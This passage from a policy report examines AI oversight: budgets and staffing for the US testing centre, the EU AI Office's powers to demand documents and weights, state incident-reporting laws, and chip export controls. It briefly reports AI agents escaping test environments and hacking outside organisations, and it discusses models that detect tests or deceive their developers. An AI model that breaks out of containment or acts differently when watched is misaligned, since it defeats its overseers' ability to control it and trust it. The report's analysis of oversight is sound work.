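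CAISSI has continued to publish on methods. In early December, NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift (how much a model improves a person's ability to do something). The centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during a model's training or testing. This work is useful to other testers, but the public learns nothing from it about any particular American model.

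### What a stronger centre would cost

CAISSI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. The Institute for Progress puts the American figure for 2026 at about $15 million because it counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which would make the British budget almost six times as large. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the whole government budget.

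The administration's 2027 budget request to Congress, drawn up before Mythos came out, included $27 million for the centre. The Institute for Progress estimates that a "limited" centre would need a similar amount, $26 million a year. It could run its core tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but could do little with industry or other countries. An "equipped" centre, able to do everything assigned to it in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, would need $84 million.

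The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more ambitious body called CAISI+, which would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Both estimates come from organisations that want a bigger centre, so neither is disinterested. The two plans' categories do not match exactly, so the comparison below is approximate.

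| Item | Institute for Progress | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing in expertise; building tests and standards | $28.1m a year | 40–60% of staff, on evaluation and safety research |
| Running tests and monitoring AI progress | $13.7m a year | 25–35% of staff, on attacking models, assessing misuse and managing security |
| Sharing findings; work with industry and other countries | $10.2m a year | 10–15% of staff, on policy and strategy |
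| Leadership, support, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32m a year | 15–20% of staff on support, plus computing |
| Set-up | No separate sum | $155–275m |
| Emergency role | Not priced | Direct warnings to the president and National Security Council |
| Total per year | $84m | $67–155m |

The two plans imply technical teams of similar size. The Institute for Progress assumes each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. If the $52 million in the first three rows of its column is all for staff, it would pay for about 150 people. The Federation wants 80 to 150 technical staff.

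Computing accounts for much of the difference. The Institute for Progress sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million a year. That should be enough for tests in which the model stays on the developer's computers.

The Federation wants the government to be able to hold a model's weights, because some tests require full access to them. It suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, far fewer than the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Because a foreign state would have good reason to steal the weights, the chips would have to sit in a facility cut off from outside networks and secure against the most capable attackers, and no AI company or existing data centre is that secure.

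Over five years at constant prices, the Institute for Progress's plan would cost $420 million. The Federation's would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, including set-up. The Institute's estimate is the better guide for the work CAISI does now, because it prices each task and checks its staffing against similar organisations, but it would be too low for a centre that stored the weights of unreleased models. The Federation's range is wide partly because it depends on decisions about security and emergency duties that nobody has yet made.

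Neither budget would require companies to hand over their model weights. The Federation recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs legal powers to obtain access to models or information about incidents. It also recommends making the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to submit assessments for the president's daily intelligence briefing. The centre's officials are already growing closer to the White House informally, and this change would formalise that relationship and set out the centre's duties in law.

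The government could fund an $84 million centre from NIST's existing budget. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and its leaders can redirect roughly 70% of that, so the centre would take about 11% of the flexible part. Other laboratories would lose funding, but the figures suggest that CAISI is small mainly because Congress and the administration have given it a low priority.

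### Hiring people who could work at an AI company

CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for fewer than thirty employees if each cost about $350,000. Many of the people it needs could earn far more elsewhere than on the ordinary federal pay scale, which topped out at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. That would be about $390,000 and at least $976,000.

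Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment. Some candidates hold shares in the companies they would test and might have to sell those shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his stake in Anthropic.

The government has several ways around the ordinary rules:

- NIST can pay senior scientists and specialists above the normal cap by appointing them to special senior posts. It can also use the "excepted service", which lets an agency hire outside the usual competitive procedure.
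- CAISSI can borrow people from other agencies, or from universities and nonprofits under a law on temporary exchanges.
- Tech Force, a programme launched in 2025, brings technologists into government for limited terms. The June order told the federal personnel office to expand its cybersecurity hiring.
- A presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued alongside the order, calls for a reserve of vetted outside experts. Horizon has also started a fellowship to move specialists into federal offices quickly.

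Borrowed staff and short-term appointees can fill a gap within months, but the Institute for Progress considers temporary assignments too piecemeal to staff even its limited centre.

The Federation proposes a national AI laboratory run by a contractor, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. This would let the laboratory pay more than federal scales allow, and its researchers could publish work that a company might keep secret. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. If this one took as long, the models it was meant to study would be several generations old by the time it opened. The sponsoring department must also know enough to judge the contractor's work, so CAISI would still need experts of its own.

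A small hiring budget and insecure jobs, as well as limited pay, help explain why the centre has so few staff. The better-funded British institute caps pay for most posts at £145,000, roughly the same as the American cap, yet it has more than three times as many staff. It has also offered more job security. CAISI recruited a respected researcher from Anthropic as director, but the White House removed him within the week. Most people with direct experience of building frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, so anyone thinking of joining CAISI now has to consider whether the president will fall out with the company they worked for.

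## The European AI Office: checking developers' claims under binding law

Unlike the British and American testing centres, the European AI Office can demand a developer's documents, obtain access to a model's weights, and keep the model off the European market. The Office is part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), and enforces the EU's AI Act of 2024 against companies that make general-purpose models. Companies that offer their models in the EU have the same duties under the Act wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the Office could not enforce those duties until August 2026, and its publicly known enforcement since then consists of requests for information.

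### What developers must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, have further duties. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

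Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, sets out the further duties. A developer must test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

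The Act leaves the methods open, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 supplies them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, as the law firm Sidley (2025) explains. Its safety chapter asks for three documents:

- A **safety framework** covers the whole company. It describes which risks the company looks for, how much of each it would accept, and what it will do as its models approach that level.
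- A **model report** covers one model. It gives the Office the test results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The company normally sends it before the model goes on sale.
- An **incident report** follows a serious failure. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

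Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have all signed the Code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta has not, and the Commission has told companies that haven't signed to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information.

Developers still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Under the Code, each company at least puts its threshold in writing, so the Office can hold the company to it.

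### The powers, step by step

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

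The Omnibus did not postpone the Office's powers over frontier models, and it extended the Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own model and to those inside very large online platforms. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. This extra time matters little for catastrophic risk, because newer models have overtaken almost all of them.

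The Office prefers to start by talking with developers. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

*Article 91* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

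Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the Office may test a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the company may have to provide source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and as much access as its own employees have. The Commission can also order the company to stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

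**Demanding changes.** *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the Commission to require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall only has to meet the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". But a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in court, so the Office's legal power depends heavily on how well it can test models. The Commission can act sooner under the implementing regulation, which allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

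*Article 101* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The 3% limit also applies to companies that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives a limit of 1% for them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

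### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives no serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon.

The Office would first have to find out what the company means by serious help. One framework might set the threshold at helping a novice reproduce a known pathogen, and another at helping an expert design a new one. The same model could cross the first threshold and stay well below the second. The Office can object that the company's definition is too lax, but it has no official threshold to replace it with.

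The Office then reviews the evidence in the model report, which might include scores on questions about laboratory problems, specialists' attempts to extract dangerous instructions, and a trial comparing novices who used the model with novices who used only a search engine. The Office can ask for the full transcripts, the exact version of the model in each test, and how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. These details can change what a result means. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it could have answered correctly, so a test with the safeguards on is weak evidence of what an attacker could learn after defeating them.

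The Office can repeat some of this testing. It could rerun the question sets within days. With access to the weights, it could retrain a copy of the model not to refuse and compare the scores. If the scores rose sharply, the company's report would have understated the model's knowledge. The Office could also send the same prompts to the copy it received and to the public version, to check that the company had supplied the model it sells.

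Other evidence is much harder to reproduce. A trial with novices in a real laboratory takes months, and the company might release a successor before the Office had organised one. The Office would probably have to rely on the company's trial or a contractor's. It would also have to trust that the company had disclosed every test it ran, including those that went badly. The threat of a fine discourages concealment, and since August employees have been able to report violations through a confidential channel, but the Office might still not find out.

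The conclusion is the hardest part to check, because "no serious help" covers everything anyone might do with the model. No set of tests can settle that, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six oversight systems. The Office can establish that a company ran the tests it described and reported them honestly. It could say at most that competent people looked hard for dangerous help and did not find any.

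### Who does the checking

Even checking developers' claims requires specialists. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. Three days later, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of them joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the British institute, which has no law to enforce. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph reports that the think tank also found that the Office's projected budget looks too small.

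Outside help fills part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, including tests for biological and cyber risks. The British institute receives many times that amount each year.

The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. Panel members serve renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members, according to the European Commission. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety reports, and several people whose job is testing frontier models.

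The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel, besides advising, can vote by simple majority to send the Office a formal alert about a model, which can lead to information requests, an evaluation and corrective measures. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. These rules let outsiders prompt the Office when it is too busy or too cautious to act, although the Office still decides what to do.

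The need for independence limits the Commission's choice of evaluators. When appointing a person or firm, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but people learn to test frontier models mainly by working for or with the few companies that make them. Christoph describes qualified independent evaluators as even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

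### The first months of enforcement

Although these powers were due to begin soon, the Commission did not get quick access to Anthropic's Mythos, the most worrying model of the spring. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, and Anthropic came under pressure to offer access to Mythos, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission got access in June, after months of asking. By then the British institute, whose testing is voluntary and which has a strong technical reputation, had long since published its findings on Mythos.

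The Office's first hard cases were two incidents in July. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Companies were already required to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so.

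The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

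The Commission also toughened its language. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external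 evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the Office wants to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to a model before it goes on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if nobody could ask how a company contains its models while testing them. Even so, a court could find that the duty applies only once a model is on the market. The Office would then have no authority over a model during the months when it is newest and least understood, and when its developer may already be using it to write code.

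The absence of fines after four months is weak evidence about the Office's willingness to impose them. Under the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, according to Christoph. AI changes quickly, however, and a fine imposed in late 2027 would concern models that their developers had already replaced.

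### Reports to California and New York

Two American states have also passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents to a state office, but neither state can test a model or stop its release.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
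|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time limit | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Can the state test the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it order a recall? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

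California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. It can pass on a warning, but it was not created to judge whether a developer's account of a failure is complete. New York's financial regulator has long experience of examining powerful companies, but its specialists' expertise is in banks and insurers. Neither state's law sets a minimum number of technical staff for the office that receives the reports.

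In both states the attorney general can sue a company that fails to report or makes false statements. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The reports may still be useful, because employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with the precautions it has told the state and the public it takes. Rost notes that SB 53 covers reporting and gives nobody authority over deployment.

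California's law is clearer than Europe's about models used internally. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, even if they have not sold the models. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face hack might not have qualified as a loss-of-control incident.

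### Can an overseer check what it cannot understand?

Rost's central argument is that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate what it oversees. Disclosure stops helping if an AI system becomes much more capable than the people examining it. A company can be made to reveal how a simple sentencing tool works, and any statistician can then check the tool. But if a frontier model detects a test and changes its behaviour, examiners may have its weights and training records and still not know what it would do elsewhere.

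Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and a centrifuge does not behave differently during an inspection. The inspectors do not need to be more capable than the engineers who built the plant. Rost thinks that verifying an AI system's capabilities requires an evaluator about as capable as the system, so a treaty modelled on nuclear inspection would copy the institution without the physical measurements that make it work.

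This is too strong as a general rule, because checking evidence is often easier than producing it. Tax inspectors catch fraud at companies they could not run, and drug regulators reject medicines they could not have invented. Without matching a model's abilities, the Office can discover that a company tested the wrong version, left out bad results or kept an agent in an insecure environment. The argument is much stronger for alignment, where the evidence is how a system behaves and the system may adjust its behaviour to pass the test.

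Rost rates the AI Act's ability to correct or halt AI systems as "adequate" and the British institute's as "failing", mainly because only the Act provides legal powers. These ratings are inconclusive. Rost acknowledges that they are one person's judgement and that the six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The ratings also predate the Office's enforcement powers.

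Another answer is to require the developer to show that a model is safe enough before it goes on the market, rather than require the regulator to show that it is dangerous. American medical regulation works roughly this way. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, none of them based on generative AI. Rost sees this as a sign that the FDA may lack the tools to evaluate generative devices. But a regulator that withholds approval because nobody can yet demonstrate safety still protects patients, even if it cannot evaluate the devices itself.

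The approach still needs a regulator able to recognise a bad argument, and it does not help if the developer is mistaken too. If a model deceived its developer, the developer would pass on worthless evidence in good faith. METR's finding that Anthropic could not confidently rule out misalignment suggests that even the best-informed company may be unable to meet a demanding standard. A regulator that applied such a standard strictly might have to block every new frontier model, and it would face intense pressure to relent.

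The AI Act adopts only part of this approach. Developers have to produce the evidence, and inadequate testing is itself a breach of Article 55, so the Office can act against a careless company without proving that its model is dangerous. But developers don't need the Office's approval to release a model. After release, the Office has to find a breach or raise a substantiated concern, and the model stays on the market if neither side can resolve the doubts about it.

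## US chip export controls: checking where computing power goes

Advanced chips are easier for a state to monitor than the models trained on them. They are physical objects that do not change when inspected, and the best cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's chips.

Developers also need a great many chips at once. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip from 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second if it runs at 40% of its top speed. A hundred of these chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level of training computation at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The 16,000 that Meta used for one of its Llama models would need 18 days. A suitcase of smuggled chips therefore matters little, and a state can concentrate on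 shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these restrictions, along with controls on other exports with both civilian and military uses.

### Licences, visits and fines

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to a restricted buyer must apply for a licence, and the Bureau can attach conditions. In January 2026 it set conditions for certain sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, which can confirm which chips it contains, but someone else has to find out where they end up.

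Export control officers carry out end-use checks abroad, visiting buyers to see whether the goods are there and being used as the licence allows. In June 2025 the Bureau had 12 such officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials abroad, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, was asking Congress for 65. The figures below come from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), except those for the whole Bureau, which come from Mondaq.

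| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122m | $301m |
| Enforcement posts | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole Bureau | $235m | $450m |

The US exports roughly $2 trillion of goods a year, most of which need no licence. To find the illegal shipments, the Bureau has about six cents of enforcement money for every $1,000 of exports. Kessler testified that the Bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The small enforcement budget relative to exports supports his claim, though agency heads tend to say this at budget hearings.

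The Bureau's fines rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, much faster than its staff grew. Kessler's main examples were settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million with Cadence over chip-design software, and $36 million in a case involving Bosch. Record fines are weak evidence that the Bureau is stopping smugglers, because large companies like the ones Kessler cited have reputations to protect and assets that an American court can reach, while a trading firm set up last year to buy servers has neither.

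### Servers diverted through Southeast Asia

Kessler also mentioned an indictment, made public in March 2026, of three people over a scheme to divert servers to China through Southeast Asia. According to federal prosecutors, a Southeast Asian company ordered servers containing advanced Nvidia chips from an American manufacturer and posed as the final user. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the company, where workers repacked them in unmarked boxes. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million's worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

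Auditors expected to see the servers in the buyer's warehouse. The defendants allegedly filled it with thousands of non-working replicas.

These are allegations, but they suggest that a visit can prove little. A criminal investigation in which the Bureau's agents took part uncovered the scheme after the servers had gone. The paperwork described a legitimate buyer in a permitted country, and someone counting machines would have found roughly the right number. An inspector could have done better by choosing some servers at random, switching them on and checking their chips' serial numbers against the manufacturer's records. That takes technical staff and time, so 25 officials cannot do it often.

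If each chip and its share of a server cost about $40,000, $510 million would buy nearly 13,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in just over three weeks. A control system that stopped most smuggling could therefore still miss enough chips to train a model that was recently at the frontier.

Unclear rules made evasion easier, and inspectors can do little about a sale that the exporter believes is legal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for chip exports worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had then bought advanced chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau did not clear this up until 31 May 2026, when it issued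 guidance saying that these sales had needed licences since 2023.

Nvidia's position has also shifted. The company announced expanded export control programmes on 30 November (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony").

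### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can use chips it does not possess by renting time on a data centre in another country over the internet. For nearly twenty years, American export law did not treat supplying cloud computing power as an export. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

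A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route by regulating the hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence. Owners or operators of data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

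"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at top speed, so it scores about 15,800:

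12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the 40% rate used earlier, 760 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore allows much ordinary business while catching anyone who wants to train a frontier model quickly. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, because a customer could otherwise stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of twenty linked sites.

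The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Remote use is harder to verify than a shipment because no chips cross a border. A customer may be a new company in Singapore whose owners are hard to trace. An inspector can't tell from the chips who is using them or who will rent them next month. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. Applying the exemption requires knowing whether a customer is training a recommender or a general-purpose model, but both can be trained on the same kind of chip, and the cloud company may have promised not to look at its customers' work.

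Renting leaves better records than smuggling. A cloud company knows how many chips each account used and for how long. It can also cut off a customer within minutes, whereas no one can remotely switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen. The rule may therefore work fairly well with large, established cloud companies, but much less well with small operators that have few other customers and don't check who is renting.

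This access also seems to matter to Chinese developers. "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost the access entirely.

According to the Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than by the Bureau. The Bureau now has to enforce it with its existing staff. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals contestable.

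Remote use of chips in American data centres remains a gap in the controls, because the chips never leave the country and so are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau direct authority over foreigners' use of controlled technology through the cloud. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), and senators from both parties have sponsored their own version.

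### Chips that report their location

Another proposal would have the chips themselves help to show where they are. In the simplest design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

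maximum distance in km = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a chip registered in Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server, because signals cannot travel faster than light. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

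A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion also causes delays. A disconnected chip sends no reply, but some legitimate owners keep their machines offline for security. A missing reply would therefore be a reason to send an inspector. A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have a small device in Malaysia reply in place of the chip in China, so the method also depends on how well the manufacturer protects the key.

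The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require such a mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random, because a company with notice can move incriminating equipment. The dummy servers strengthen this objection, although even a surprise visit fails if the inspector cannot tell a dummy from a working machine.

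In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's cosponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia already sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. The industry's stronger argument is that nobody has shown that tracking works against a determined smuggler.

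Customers also have reasons to object. A company may not want a supplier or a foreign government to know where its data centres are, and any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack. Foreign buyers may also fear that a chip that can report its location will later get a remote off switch. A timing check can address part of the privacy concern, because it reveals a rough distance and nothing about the customer's work, but it gives no assurance about what Washington might demand later.

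That fear could cost American companies sales if buyers turn to Chinese chips. Few buyers are likely to switch while Chinese chips are clearly worse, so the commercial objection will become stronger as those chips improve.

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill five days later. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). Congress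 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures are more likely to pass as part of one than alone.

### Could states verify a limit on AI training?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the number of operations used to train any AI model. Each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, what its large clusters were being used for, and whether it had any undisclosed clusters.

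Export controls offer some mixed evidence on the first point. Smugglers allegedly moved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks, despite a government with strong reasons to stop them. But those controls operate without China's help. Beijing has denounced the proposed chip measures (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*) and has no duty to let American officials count its chips. Under an agreement, both governments would declare their chips and admit inspectors, who could switch machines on and check serial numbers. In that respect, the smuggling record probably makes verification look harder than it would be.

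In another respect, the export control case makes the task look easier. Smugglers have to buy chips from someone else, whereas a government that wanted to cheat could make its own and hide them on a military base. Export records would not help find those chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Huawei released a phone in 2023 with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than American controls were meant to allow.

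Export controls offer the least guidance on the second point, what a cluster is doing. Under the remote-access rule, operators report who their customers are and how much computing power those customers use. To enforce a training limit, inspectors would need to know what the computation was for. A cluster of 16,000 H100s draws about 20 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but it can draw as much when answering users' questions as when training a new model. Inspectors would need operators' logs and some way to confirm that nobody had altered them, and companies would resist showing a rival country how they train their models.

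Any numerical limit would also become outdated. The first American controls relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another, and CSIS explains that manufacturers could get around this by selling chips with adjustable speeds. The controls also made too little allowance for what a developer could achieve by combining many weaker chips. A limit on training operations would similarly become less effective as better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

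Location checks could help the United States and China keep their lists of chips accurate, but each would have to trust the secret keys in hardware that the other had made. The Chip Security Act can require a location-checking mechanism in the chips that American companies export, but China would have to agree to put one in its own chips.

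## Gene synthesis and pathogen research: screening orders and inspecting laboratories

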